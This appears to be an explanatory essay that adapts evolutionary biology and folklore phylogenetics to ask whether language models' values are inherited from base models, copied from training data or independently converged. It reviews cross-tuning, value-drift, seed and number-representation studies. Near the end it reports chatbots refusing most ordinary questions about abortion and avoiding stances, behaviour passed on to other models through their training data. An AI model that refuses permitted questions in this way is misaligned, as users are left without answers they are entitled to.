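Even a strong signal does not prove that models inherited a value through their weights. Sibling models often have the same developer, who may have trained each of them separately to give the same advice. A weak signal is ambiguous too. Post-training may have changed the value so thoroughly that the base model no longer affects it, or the scores may be too noisy. Felsenstein allowed one exception to his warning about ordinary statistics, for traits that respond almost immediately to current conditions. A value might qualify if developers reward it so heavily that it ends up the same whatever the base model. That needs evidence, because Christian and colleagues found that reward models can retain the leanings of their base models through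 extensive training.

### Counting origins

Paech's toolkit uses parsimony to build trees, but researchers can also use parsimony to count how many times a trait arose on an existing tree. They label the trait as present or absent in each ancestor, choosing the labels that require the fewest changes.

Suppose a researcher compares eight models, four in family A and two each in families B and C. Each family has its own base model, and the developers trained the three base models from separate random weights. All the models in A and C prefer telling the patient, and neither model in B does. A model with random weights produces gibberish and has no preference about patients, so the researcher knows the starting state of every family, which biologists rarely do. In the history with the fewest changes, the preference arose twice, once before the models in A split and once before those in C did.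 The six models that agree therefore represent two origins.

That count is a minimum. If developers trained each of A's four models separately to prefer telling, the shortest history would still show a single gain in their common ancestor. Felsenstein warned about this error, which occurs whenever the same change happens independently in sister lineages. With models, the researcher can often check by giving the base model the story as a passage to continue and comparing the probabilities of the two decisions. If A's base model shows no preference, its four descendants must have gained it later. That would be parallel evolution, with as many as four origins in A alone.

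The answer also depends on how the families are related. Suppose that A, B and C instead descend from one older base model, which split into all three at the same time, and that an outgroup, a model that branched off before that ancestor, lacks the preference. The preference could have arisen separately in A and C, or it could have arisen once in the common ancestor and been lost in B. Both histories require two changes, so they are equally parsimonious. If A and C turned out to share a more recent ancestor that B did not, the shortest history would be a single gain in that ancestor.

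She can also break the tie if she knows how likely models are to gain or lose the preference. Suppose each branch has a 2% chance of a gain and an 8% chance of a loss. The history with two gains, in which B never acquires the preference, then has a probability of 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.0004. The history with one gain followed by a loss in B has a probability of 0.02 × 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 0.0014, three and a half times as high. If gains were more likely than losses, the two-gain history would be more probable.

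A trait can also be common because lineages rarely lose it, even if they seldom gain it. *Semantics drives analogical change in Germanic strong verb paradigms* (Craevschi, Babinski and Cathcart, 2025) examines 107 verbs in 14 Germanic languages, including verbs like "sting, stung, stung", in which the past tense and the participle have the same vowel. This pattern was more common in languages that use the participle to narrate past events, mainly because verbs in those languages tended to keep the pattern once they had it. There was less evidence that other verbs acquired it. The same could be true of a value. If models get a preference for candour from their training text, and developers only avoid training it away, then its frequency reflects the text more than the developers' efforts.

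A preference that seems to have originated twice on a tree of weights may have originated once and then been copied. For example, C's developer may have trained its base model on text from one of A's models. Methods for identifying a student's teacher can help check for this, and so can dates. If C's developer finished training before any model from A was available, C can't have learned the preference from A, although both might have learned it from some older model.

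The tree also affects how common the preference appears to be. Six of the eight models (75%) have it, but only two of the three families (67%) do. Macklin-Cordes and Round describe ways to weight each case by how many close relatives it has. For the Pama-Nyungan consonants, a simple count gave 73%, and two weighting methods gave 71% and 76%. The correction was small there, but it could be large in a survey where half the models were fine-tunes of Llama.

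### Relating a value to something else

The researcher may also want to know what a value goes with. For example, are models with more preference training more candid? An ordinary regression would fit the equation

candour = a + b × amount of preference training + error

and assume that each model's error is independent of the others. Phylogenetic regression fits the same equation but expects relatives to have similar errors, according to the matrix that lambda and K also use. If all the descendants of one base model are unusually candid, the method treats this mostly as one surprise about the base model instead of a separate surprise about each descendant.

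Felsenstein's own solution, independent contrasts, gives the same result under Brownian motion and is easier to follow by hand. It relies on the fact that any difference between two siblings must have arisen after they split. Suppose two sibling fine-tunes score 80 and 90 for candour, and their branches have lengths of 1 and 4, where length means expected variance. The researcher divides the difference of 10 by √(1 + 4) to get a standardized contrast of 4.5. She then replaces the two siblings with an estimate of their parent, weighted toward the one on the shorter branch:

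(80 ÷ 1 + 90 ÷ 4) ÷ (1 ÷ 1 + 1 ÷ 4) = 82

Because the parent's value is only an estimate, she adds (1 × 4) ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.8, to the length of the parent's own branch. She repeats the procedure until one model is left, which gives n − 1 independent contrasts for n models. She does the same for the amount of preference training and checks whether the two sets of contrasts are correlated.

The method needs branch lengths, for which language models have no obvious unit. It also assumes that siblings change independently, which is doubtful given the parallel changes in sibling models' records on Hugging Face. Felsenstein listed shared selective pressures as a reason to doubt Brownian motion, the method's model of how traits change. In an alternative, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model, a trait still varies at random but tends to move toward an optimum. This seems to describe preference training better,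 although different developers may have different optima. Huey and colleagues recount that one reviewer of Felsenstein's manuscript called his method "a very unsatisfactory solution" but recommended publishing it.

A cruder test avoids most of these requirements. A student suggested to Felsenstein that researchers could compare pairs of close relatives, such as two seals, two whales and two bats, without knowing how the pairs are related to one another. The pairs must not overlap on the tree. With models, a researcher could take one pair of siblings from each of six families and check whether the sibling with more preference training is more candid. The probability that all six pairs would agree by chance, in either direction, is 1 in 32. This method discards at least half the data, but it relies on close relationships, which are the part of the tree that people know best.

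### The precedent of Little Red Riding Hood

Models can copy values from models they do not descend from, and none of the methods so far can detect this copying on its own. Folklorists have the same difficulty with stories, because people learn them from travellers as well as from their parents. Tehrani (2013), in *The Phylogeny of Little Red Riding Hood*, tried to distinguish descent from borrowing in 58 tales from 33 populations. He recorded 72 features of each plot, such as whether the victim is one child or several and whether the villain is a wolf, an ogre or a tiger.

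Folklorists already recognized two types of tale in Europe. In Little Red Riding Hood, a wolf attacks a girl at her grandmother's house. In The Wolf and the Kids, a wolf pretends to be a mother goat so that her young will let it in. Tales from Africa and East Asia had features of both. Tehrani built trees with three methods and found the two European types each time. He also calculated the retention index, which is 1 if a tree can explain every similarity as inherited and falls toward 0 as similarities conflict with the tree. The index was 0.72, compared with averages of 0.59 for 21 other cultural datasets and 0.61 for 21 biological ones.

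Most of the African tales belonged with The Wolf and the Kids. The exception was an Ibo tale from Nigeria, which Tehrani's trees placed among European versions of Little Red Riding Hood. Its collector had already concluded that it was a translation of the European story. The method detected this known case of borrowing because the whole tale had moved, along with its many details.

The East Asian tales, in which a tiger or monster gets into bed with a group of children by posing as their grandmother, were harder to explain. Some scholars thought that they preserved the common ancestor of the two European types. If so, that ancestor should have had the features that the East Asian tales share with one type or the other. Tehrani examined five striking ones, including the dialogue about the grandmother's strange appearance and the child's escape by asking to go to the toilet. His reconstructions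 suggested that the ancestor probably had none of them, although one method still gave the dialogue a probability of about a third. He concluded that East Asian storytellers had probably combined the two European types. In support of this, the division between the European types became clearer when he removed the East Asian tales, appearing in 83% of analyses of randomly resampled plot features, compared with 62% before.

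Tehrani's test makes inheritance from that ancestor unlikely, but it does not distinguish borrowing from independent invention. He dismissed independent invention because he thought the resemblances were too numerous and striking. That is reasonable for specific dialogue, such as a child's remark about her grandmother's big eyes, but much less convincing for a general theme that storytellers anywhere might think of, such as the danger of trusting strangers. Most values are more like the theme than the dialogue. Two models that advise honesty in similar cases could easily have acquired the trait separately, unless they also share arbitrary details such as odd exceptions.

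### Separating several causes at once

With enough models, a statistical model can estimate how much of the variation in a value goes with each of several possible causes. In a mixed model of this kind, each model's score is the sum of an overall average, an effect of its weight descent, an effect of its training data, an effect of its developer, and a remainder. The researcher makes one matrix for each of the three causes. W records how much weight history each pair of models shares. D records how much of their training text overlaps. C is 1 for two models from the same company and 0 otherwise. If w, d and c are the shares of the variance that go with these causes, the expected correlation between two models is

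w × W + d × D + c × C

Suppose that weight descent accounts for 40% of the variance, data for 30%, the developer for 20%, and the remainder for 10%.

| Pair of models | W | D | C | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes of one base model by different companies | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Two models that one company trained from separate random weights on the same text | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
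| Models from different companies with half their text in common | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 |

In practice, the researcher starts with the observed scores and calculates the shares from them. The last row gives 0.5 × d = 0.15, so d is 0.3. The middle row then gives c = 0.2, and the first gives w = 0.4. Software fits all the pairs at once, but it depends on the same kinds of contrast.

This works only if the causes sometimes occur separately. The best-known chatbots come from companies that train their own base models, choose their own data and do their own post-training. In a survey of these chatbots, two models from the same company would have high values in all three matrices, and two from different companies would have low ones, except for whatever web text they share. If models from the same company had a correlation of 0.7, the researcher could attribute it entirely to weights, entirely to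 the developer, or partly to each, and all three explanations would fit the data equally well. Her estimates for each cause would be very uncertain. To narrow them, she needs models that share some of these causes but not others, such as outsiders' fine-tunes of published weights or a company's separately initialized models.

Graça da Silva and Tehrani (2016) faced a similar overlap in *Comparative phylogenetic analyses uncover the ancient roots of Indo-European folktales*. They asked whether 50 Indo-European-speaking populations shared tales because they spoke related languages, which suggests common descent, or because they lived near one another, which suggests borrowing. They predicted whether a population had a tale from whether its linguistic relatives and its geographical neighbours had it, rather than using a mixed model to divide up the variance. Related populations often live close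 together, and 110 pairs were both relatives and neighbours. But 224 pairs were only relatives and 265 were only neighbours, which was enough to estimate the two effects separately.

Graça da Silva and Tehrani began with 275 tales and found a significant phylogenetic signal in 100. For 81 of those 100, populations were more likely to have the tale if their linguistic relatives had it, even after allowing for geography. Only 36 were more likely to be shared by geographical neighbours, and 56 were less likely to be. These counts leave out the 175 tales without a signal, where borrowing may have been much more important, so they don't show that borrowing is rare in folklore. Studying only the values with a strong signal among language models would bias the results toward inheritance in the same way.

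An analysis of models should also include a matrix for distillation, showing which models learned from another's output. Both this matrix and D would involve a lot of guesswork, because companies disclose so little. If a matrix is missing or inaccurate, the analysis attributes its variance to whichever other matrix resembles it most. For example, if a company trained all its chatbots on the output of one rival, the analysis would probably attribute values that came from the rival to the company. Macklin-Cordes and Round say that borrowing remains a hard problem for linguists and biologists too, because networks of contact are far more complicated mathematically than trees.

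### Too few families

Even a perfect pattern may not be statistically significant. In the example with families A, B and C, there are 28 ways to choose which two of the eight models lack the preference. In two of those 28, they make up a whole family, either B or C. A pattern that fits the families this neatly would occur by chance 7% of the time.

Testing more relatives would help show whether the preference runs in families. If each family were twice as large and the pattern stayed the same, the corresponding probability would be about 0.1%, and the researcher could be confident that it does. But she would still have only two families with the preference and one without, which is almost no evidence about why it runs in families.

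Suppose a researcher thinks that written guidelines about honesty make models candid. She finds six unrelated families, three whose developers wrote such guidelines and three whose developers did not, and only the first three are candid. There are 20 ways to choose three families out of six, so the probability of a perfect match by chance is 5%. With four families, two of each kind, it would be 17%. Testing more models from each family would not change these figures. The figures are also valid only if the families are independent, which is not the case for families trained on much of the same web text.

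### Values that every model shares

All of these methods explain differences between models, so they can't show where a value came from when every model has it. Both MSE₀ and MSE are then zero, which leaves K undefined, and every lambda fits equally well. A mixed model puts the shared value into the overall average and leaves no variation for the three causes to explain. Parsimony still counts one gain for every separately initialized family, but the value may have had a single source if the families learned it from the same text. This limitation is serious because the most interesting values are often those that nearly all models share.

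Testing an outgroup can help distinguish a special adaptation from an inherited trait. Huey and colleagues describe early studies of the marine iguana of the Galápagos, which feeds underwater. Physiologists interpreted several of its abilities as special adaptations to diving. Others later found many of the same abilities in related lizards that do not dive. The marine iguana had inherited them from ancestors that lived on land, which studies of that species alone could not have shown.

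For a value that all chatbots share, the most useful outgroup is a model that lacks one suspected source of the value but otherwise resembles the chatbots. If the suspected source is web text, the outgroup should be trained on something else. If it might be preference training, base models can serve as the outgroup. The outgroup must also be capable enough to understand the dilemma, because random answers from a weak model aren't evidence that it lacks the value. Graça da Silva and Tehrani faced a similar problem when they used Hittite, an ancient language, as an outgroup but had no record of Hittite magic tales. They tested for phylogenetic signal with every tale coded as absent among the Hittites, then again with every tale coded as present, and the results were stable. A researcher with an unreliable outgroup could make the same check. But almost every capable model has learned from web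 text, so testing some values would require training a new model as the outgroup.

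## Experiments that separate inheritance from independent origin

Researchers can separate the possible causes of a shared value more easily by training models themselves, changing one cause at a time, than by surveying finished chatbots. If they train copies of one base model on different data, any consistent difference between the copies must come from the training, because their ancestry is the same. Any consistent difference between different base models given identical training must come from the bases. Botanists use the same reasoning when they grow seeds from a mountain and a valley in one garden. If the mountain plants still grow shorter, the difference is inherited and not just a response to mountain weather.

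Varying both the base model and the fine-tuning data is more informative than varying one. A researcher could fine-tune base models A and B on each of two datasets, then measure how often each of the four resulting models advises a doctor to tell her patient a grim diagnosis.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base A | 90% | 80% |
| Base B | 60% | 50% |

Changing the base moves the score by 30 points and changing the dataset moves it by 10, so ancestry matters more here. If B's scores were 80% and 90% instead, A would be more candid with dataset 1 than with dataset 2, but B would be less candid, so neither ancestry nor the dataset could explain the results alone. The researcher also has to repeat each combination with several random seeds, which determine chance details of training such as the order of the examples, because a 10-point difference could otherwise be luck.

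### Cross-tuning

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used this design, which they call cross-tuning, in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* to find out where language models get their cognitive biases. Cognitive biases are systematic errors of judgement, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".

Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and T5-11B from Google. They trained each model separately on two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three random seeds per dataset, which gave them 12 models. Developers had already used Tulu-2 to turn OLMo into an assistant and Flan to do the same for T5. Flan covers more than 1,000 kinds of language task in single question-and-answer exchanges, while Tulu-2 has many longer conversations.

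They tested every model for 32 biases by comparing its answers to two versions of a question. In a test for anchoring, the model decides what share of some equipment to allocate to a new procedure. One version first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. If the mention of 74% raises the answer, the model gets a positive score. Scores run from −1 to 1, and 0 means the extra wording made no systematic difference.

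Belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, gave the clearest result. On one version of the belief-bias test, the original OLMo assistant scored −0.32 and the original T5 assistant scored 0.50. All six new OLMo models had negative scores and all six new T5 models had positive ones, whichever dataset they were trained on. Other biases were much less stable. For example, the three T5 models trained on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for in-group bias, though they differed only in their random seeds.

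To compare whole profiles, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in 32-dimensional space and measured how well the points grouped by base model or by instruction data. For each model, let a be its average distance to the other models in its group, and b its average distance to the models in the other group. Its silhouette score is

(b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

The average score is near 1 if the groups are tight and well separated, and near 0 if the grouping makes no difference. The researchers calculated it for the 32 overall scores, and again for 6,000 scores from individual scenarios, which covered 30 of the biases with 200 scenarios each.

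| Grouping | 32 bias scores | 6,000 scenario scores |
|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| By a clustering algorithm without labels | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Grouping by base model worked better than grouping by instruction data both times. Grouping by instruction data was statistically significant only for the scenario scores. The clustering algorithm was not given the models' origins, but when it used the scenario scores, it divided the models by base with only two exceptions.

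Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining. The base model had more influence than the instruction data, but its silhouette score of 0.104 is low. On the 32 bias scores, models with the same base were on average only about 11% closer together than models with different bases, compared with about 4% for models with the same instruction data. Variation between seeds probably accounts for much of the remaining distance.

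They repeated the analysis on six models that other developers had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 or Mistral, using either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. The silhouette score was 0.096 for grouping by base model and 0.014 for grouping by instruction data. This is encouraging, because these models had different developers and training methods. But six models can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so the best possible grouping would come up by chance a tenth of the time, and no result could have been statistically significant.

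The main experiment also had features that probably made the instruction data look less important than it was. To save computing time, Itzhak and colleagues cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used low-rank adaptation instead of full fine-tuning. Their models recovered at least 85% of the original assistants' improvement on MMLU, but not all of the change in bias. On one test of belief bias, the original T5 assistant scored 0.50, while the new T5 models trained on Flan averaged 0.10. The Tulu-2 mixture also includes some Flan examples and ShareGPT conversations, so the datasets overlapped in both comparisons.

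The main experiment uses only two base models, OLMo and T5, which differ in size and architecture as well as training text, so "pretraining" covers all of these differences. Both models are small and old by current standards, and the experiment did not include preference training. The results concern cognitive biases and may not extend to values such as honesty, because developers often try to train models to be honest but rarely try to train them to have cognitive biases.

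### Values during post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about values. Their experiment has the same crossed structure, with two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 fine-tuned on two instruction datasets. One dataset, WildChat, contains real conversations between users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The other, Alpaca, contains instructions and replies generated by another OpenAI model. During training, the researchers repeatedly asked the models 550 questions about 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o classified each reply as supporting, neutral or opposing. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its classifications and agreed with 92%.

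The instruction data had a large and rapid effect. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral replies by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca hardly changed that share but raised the share of supportive replies by 15 points. The smaller Qwen model also became more neutral on WildChat and more supportive on Alpaca. These shifts matched the datasets, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

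Bhatia and colleagues think the WildChat models became neutral because GPT-3.5 often declined to take sides. If they are right, Llama and Qwen both acquired this trait from GPT-3.5 by horizontal transfer. In a survey of the finished models, this would look like convergence, because two separately trained families both avoid taking a position on immigration.

Preference training on two standard datasets changed the models' stances less, and Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect as minimal. That seems to understate some of their results. In one set of runs, the preference-training algorithm SimPO raised support on climate change by 27 points, more than Alpaca had raised support on immigration.

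They suggest that standard preference data has little effect on values because the better and worse replies in each pair usually differ in style rather than stance. To test this, they had a language model write one supportive and one opposing reply to each of 9,453 prompts, and trained models to prefer one side. The training algorithm PPO, which penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, left the smallest Llama model's stance on immigration almost unchanged. Another algorithm, DPO, changed it much more, especially when it rewarded a stance that the model already took fairly often. PPO also produced larger changes when the researchers weakened its penalty. How much of its parent's values a model keeps therefore depends partly on a setting that its developer chooses.

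The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions do. Many replies in WildChat and Alpaca take a position on political questions or pointedly avoid one, whereas Flan and Tulu-2 were not written to teach anchoring. A base model's leaning is more likely to survive training that rarely addresses it. Bhatia and colleagues also updated all the weights, while Itzhak and colleagues used low-rank adaptation in their main experiment.

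They also measured different things. Bhatia and colleagues measured how far each model moved during post-training, and left the influence of pretraining for later work. Suppose training on WildChat raised one base model's share of neutral replies from 20% to 58%, and another's from 40% to 75%. The data would have had a large effect on both, but the models would still be 17 points apart because of their bases. Bhatia and colleagues published their data and code, so someone could check for this by calculating how well the models group by base and by dataset.

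A model that replies neutrally may also still have a leaning. Christian and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring single words, so a neutral reply was not possible. The same kind of test on the WildChat models would show whether they had lost their base models' leanings or just learned not to express them.

### Moral distinctions inside the base model

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked inside base models for moral representations that post-training could build on. They used moral foundations theory, which divides people's moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they recorded each model's internal activity on short stories about violations, such as cruelty for care. They then subtracted the average activity on contrasting stories from the average on these stories to get a direction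 for that foundation. To test the directions, they checked, for example, whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as being about care lay further along the care direction than other posts.

They did this for seven base models from four families and for the instruction-tuned version of each. All five foundations were detectable in all seven base models, though the separation was sometimes weak. Post-training made care more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity more distinct in Mistral-7B, but made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B. It had little effect on the largest Llama model. Yu and colleagues conclude that moral structure forms in pretraining and that post-training selectively alters it.

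The directions also influence what the models say. When Yu and colleagues artificially increased a model's activity along one of them, its answers to a moral questionnaire shifted toward the corresponding moral foundation, and the shift was close to proportional to the increase in 68 of 70 cases. Post-training more than tripled the average size of this effect in Llama-3.1-8B but at least halved it in the Qwen models.

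This evidence fits both of the other experiments. A model can recognize that a post is about sanctity without valuing sanctity, just as an atheist can. The base model seems to supply the distinctions, and post-training can change how strongly they affect its answers. But Yu and colleagues compared finished models rather than varying the training, so they can't tell which part of post-training caused the changes. Nor is finding the five foundations in every base model evidence of separate origins, because a trait that all models share can't be used to infer ancestry. All the families learned from human writing, which already contains these distinctions.

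### Identical training with different seeds

If similar training tends to produce similar models, identical training should do so most reliably. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tests this with Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each size, it compares five training runs with the same architecture and text but different seeds. In these models, the seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the text.

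They measured how much two runs differed in their predictions of the next word fragment, using the KL divergence:

KL = the sum, over all possible fragments, of p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the two runs give to the same fragment. Suppose that after "The doctor told the", one run gives "patient" a probability of 0.8 and "family" 0.2, while the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8 ÷ 0.6) + 0.2 × log(0.2 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.09, whereas identical predictions would give 0.

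For about the first 16 training steps, all the runs gave every fragment nearly the same probability. Between steps 16 and 256 they quickly became more similar, as each learned how common the different fragments are. They then moved apart until about step 2,000, because they were starting to use context in different ways. After that they slowly grew more similar again, and the larger models did so faster. The smallest models hardly did so at all, and ended training about as different from each other as they had begun.

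All the runs kept getting better at predicting text, even while they were becoming less alike. The differences were largest for rare fragments and for content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives). On rare fragments, the runs finished further apart than they were before training. Common words and function words such as "the" and "of" were much more stable. This is a bad sign for the stability of values across runs, because people discuss values mostly with content words, such as "loyal" and "betray".

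These results may not apply well to a modern chatbot. The largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and larger ones may converge on a shared solution more reliably. The study also measured predictions on a small sample of English text rather than values, and none of the models had post-training. Post-training that rewards a particular answer could make the runs converge again.

Even so, anyone who attributes a shared value to similar training should first check that the training produces that value every time. If two models trained with the same company's recipe give different answers about the doctor, the recipe does not determine the answer, so a similar recipe at another company is a poor explanation for why its model matches one of them. Even if every run produces the same answer, that answer could still come from a quirk of the training text the runs share.

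### A demonstrated convergence

The best demonstration so far that language models converge comes from how they represent numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou et al., 2026) studied embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent each word fragment. Llama 3 has a separate embedding for every whole number from 0 to 999, and some features of these embeddings repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. A Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into regular waves, shows each repeating pattern as a spike.

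Fu and colleagues found the same spikes in Llama, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which are Transformers, the usual design for language models. They also found them in models with quite different designs and in older methods that only represent words. But the spikes also appear in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. People presumably write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than 47 or 203. The embeddings could have these spikes just because they reflect how common each number is, which would make the convergence less impressive.

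The researchers therefore tested for a deeper similarity. If a model represents numbers by their last digit, the embeddings of 7, 17 and 27 should lie in one region, apart from those of numbers with other endings. A linear classifier, which can separate groups only with straight boundaries, should then be able to identify the last digit from the embedding. Fu and colleagues measured its success with

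κ = (accuracy − accuracy of guessing) ÷ (1 − accuracy of guessing)

so that 0 means no better than chance and 100% means perfect. They trained three types of model on the same 10 billion word fragments and compared them with the raw counts.

| Source of the representation | Spikes | κ, odd or even | κ, last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet, a recent alternative design | Yes | 95% | 78% |
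| LSTM, an older design | Yes | About 0 | About 0 |
| Counts of each number in the text | Yes | About 0 | About 0 |

The LSTM had an even larger spike for the last digit than the Transformer did, but the classifier could not read any digits from its embeddings. Fu and colleagues proved that this is possible with a simple construction. Here is a small version of it, for odd and even numbers from 0 to 9, in which each embedding is a single number:

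embedding of n = A × (remainder when n is divided by 2) + B × (n ÷ 2, rounded down)

Let A be 1. If B is 0.01, the even numbers lie between 0 and 0.04 and the odd numbers between 1 and 1.04, so a single cut separates them. If B is 3, the embeddings in order are 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12 and 13. Even and odd numbers now alternate, so no single cut can classify more than six of the ten correctly. The spike is the same size in both cases, because it depends only on the difference between the odd and even averages, which is exactly 1 each time. The proof shows that a linear classifier can't beat chance without a spike, but that it may do barely better than chance even when the spike is very large.

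Fu and colleagues then altered the training text to find out what produced each similarity. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random, keeping the overall frequencies the same, the spikes remained but κ fell to about zero. Other changes removed only part of the information: κ for the last digit fell from 85% to 29% when they took the numbers in each passage from a different document, and to 45% when they allowed only one number at a time in the model's context. The deeper structure therefore depends on how numbers occur with words and with each other, while the spikes depend only on how frequent each number is.

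Fu and colleagues call both levels convergent evolution. The spikes seem closer to inheritance, since the pattern was already in the text before any model learned from it. The deeper structure fits convergence better, because it also appeared in models that never saw ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained Transformers from random weights only on addition problems with numbers of up to nine digits, and the classifier could tell odd numbers from even ones and identify last digits almost perfectly.

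Addition produces this structure because the models read and write long numbers in blocks of three digits. To add 742 and 589 within a longer sum, a model has to write 331 and carry 1, so each block of the answer is a sum with any whole thousand removed. This makes it useful to represent numbers by their remainders, particularly after division by 2, 5 and 10, which divide 1,000 evenly. When every number and answer fitted in a single block, the models did not need these remainders and did not develop the structure. What they learned instead varied with the random seed.

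The researchers could also change the outcome predictably by changing the number system. Models that learned addition in base 15 represented remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, instead of 2, 5 and 10 as in base 10. This shows that the structure depends on the number system and doesn't develop in every Transformer regardless of training. Comparisons of finished models can't provide this kind of evidence.

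The starting conditions matter too. The LSTM learned from the same text as the Transformer but did not develop the deeper structure until Fu and colleagues added shortcuts between its layers, which raised κ for the last digit to 39%. This illustrates Lankester's point that homoplasy needs similar starting material.

Large models from different developers show the same deeper structure. Fu and colleagues tested eight models, from a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and κ was above 98% in all of them for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. For division by 7, DeepSeek-V3 scored 84% and the other seven were close to chance. The shared structure is limited evidence of convergence, because all of these models learned from people who count in tens.

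### What a study of values would need

Two models may both advise telling the patient the truth in 83% of dilemmas on a questionnaire, yet decide in different ways. Besides rewording the dilemmas and reversing the options, a researcher should change one relevant fact at a time. Suppose one model stops advising disclosure when the patient has asked not to know, and the other stops when the word "honest" is removed from the question. The first is responding to the patient's wishes and the second to a word, so the models are less alike than their scores suggest. Researchers should try to explain a match as a shared value only if it survives these changes.

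The models must also start from separate random weights, with several seeds for each kind of training. Two fine-tunes of Llama share their starting weights, so they could at most show parallel evolution. Using several seeds shows whether the training reliably produces the value or produced it once by chance.

The models' training text should not contain output from a common model. Llama and Qwen acquired the same neutrality from WildChat, and many other datasets contain chatbot replies. A researcher could exclude most of these replies by using only text written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. She would also have to keep language models from rating or selecting the data, since either can pass on a preference. Subliminal learning can do so too when the models share a base. Ideally, the models would learn from separate collections of text, perhaps in different languages, so that a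 quirk of one collection could not explain the agreement.

Of the requirements, varying the training signal would do most to establish convergence. Models learned the structure of numbers both from ordinary text and from addition alone. A comparable study of honesty might train some models on human ratings of their replies and others in a game where they repeatedly exchange information with the same partners and lose future help if they lie. If both kinds of model advised the doctor to tell her patient, human ratings could not be the only explanation. The researcher could then change the game so that partners never meet again, as Fu and colleagues changed the number base. If the models trained in the game became less honest, that would be good evidence that repeated dealings favour honesty. If they stayed honest, their honesty must have come from something else, probably the text they learned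 from before the game.

Removing that text would be very difficult. Fu and colleagues could automatically find and replace every number in their data, but ideas about honesty appear in novels, court reports and apologies, often without the word "honesty". They also worked mostly with models of about 300 million parameters. Models that small might not be capable enough to give consistent answers about the doctor's dilemma, and larger models cost far more to train from scratch.

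None of the experiments on values or biases meets all these requirements. A cheaper study could take existing base models that were trained from separate random initial weights, give each several kinds of post-training, and test them with reworded dilemmas. It could show whether preference training leads different base models to the same value, but the result would apply only to base models trained on human writing.

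## What existing comparisons of model values can show

Most of the evidence on shared values comes from surveys of finished models rather than experiments. Researchers ask many chatbots the same questions and measure how similar the answers are. The surveys find a good deal of agreement, but the main ones were not designed to distinguish inheritance from convergence, and some of the agreement depends on how the researchers scored the answers.

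### How alike the models' values are

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from small personal gains to events that would affect the whole world. From each model's choices they calculated a utility for every outcome, a number representing how strongly the model favours it. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues named this trend "utility convergence", but they measured similarity without accounting for the models' ancestry, so the trend is compatible with inheritance as well as convergent evolution.

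Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again!*, found a less orderly pattern. They asked ten models about 400 questions on 20 topics, such as abortion, immigration and free speech, and repeated each question five times. They scored most answers from −1 to 1 according to which side the model took and how strongly. Their measure of the difference between two models is

distance = ½ × average, over the questions, of |score of A − score of B|

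The distance is 0 if the models always give the same answer and 1 if they always take opposite extremes. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were close, but the two models from Meta were not notably similar, and neither were the two from IBM or the two from DeepSeek. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to the GPT models. Kour and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that Alibaba trained Qwen on OpenAI's output, because overlapping data, similar architecture or shared fine-tuning goals could also explain the similarity.

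The scoring may also have reduced the distance between Qwen and GPT. The distance calculation counts a refusal as 0, the same as a neutral answer, and the GPT models refused more often than any others. The abortion questions show how much this can matter. In the table below, a score of −1 is the strongest support for abortion rights, and the last column is the product of the other two.

| Model | Responses other than refusals | Average score of those responses | Average with refusals as 0 |
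|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9% | −1.00 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 24% | −0.88 | −0.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 90% | −0.19 | −0.17 |

When asked about abortion, GPT-4 Turbo nearly always refused and took an extreme position when it did answer, while Qwen nearly always answered and took a mild one. Despite this difference, their averages in the last column are almost the same. The GPT models refused much less when they had to reason before answering, so comparing those answers would better test whether Qwen shares their opinions.

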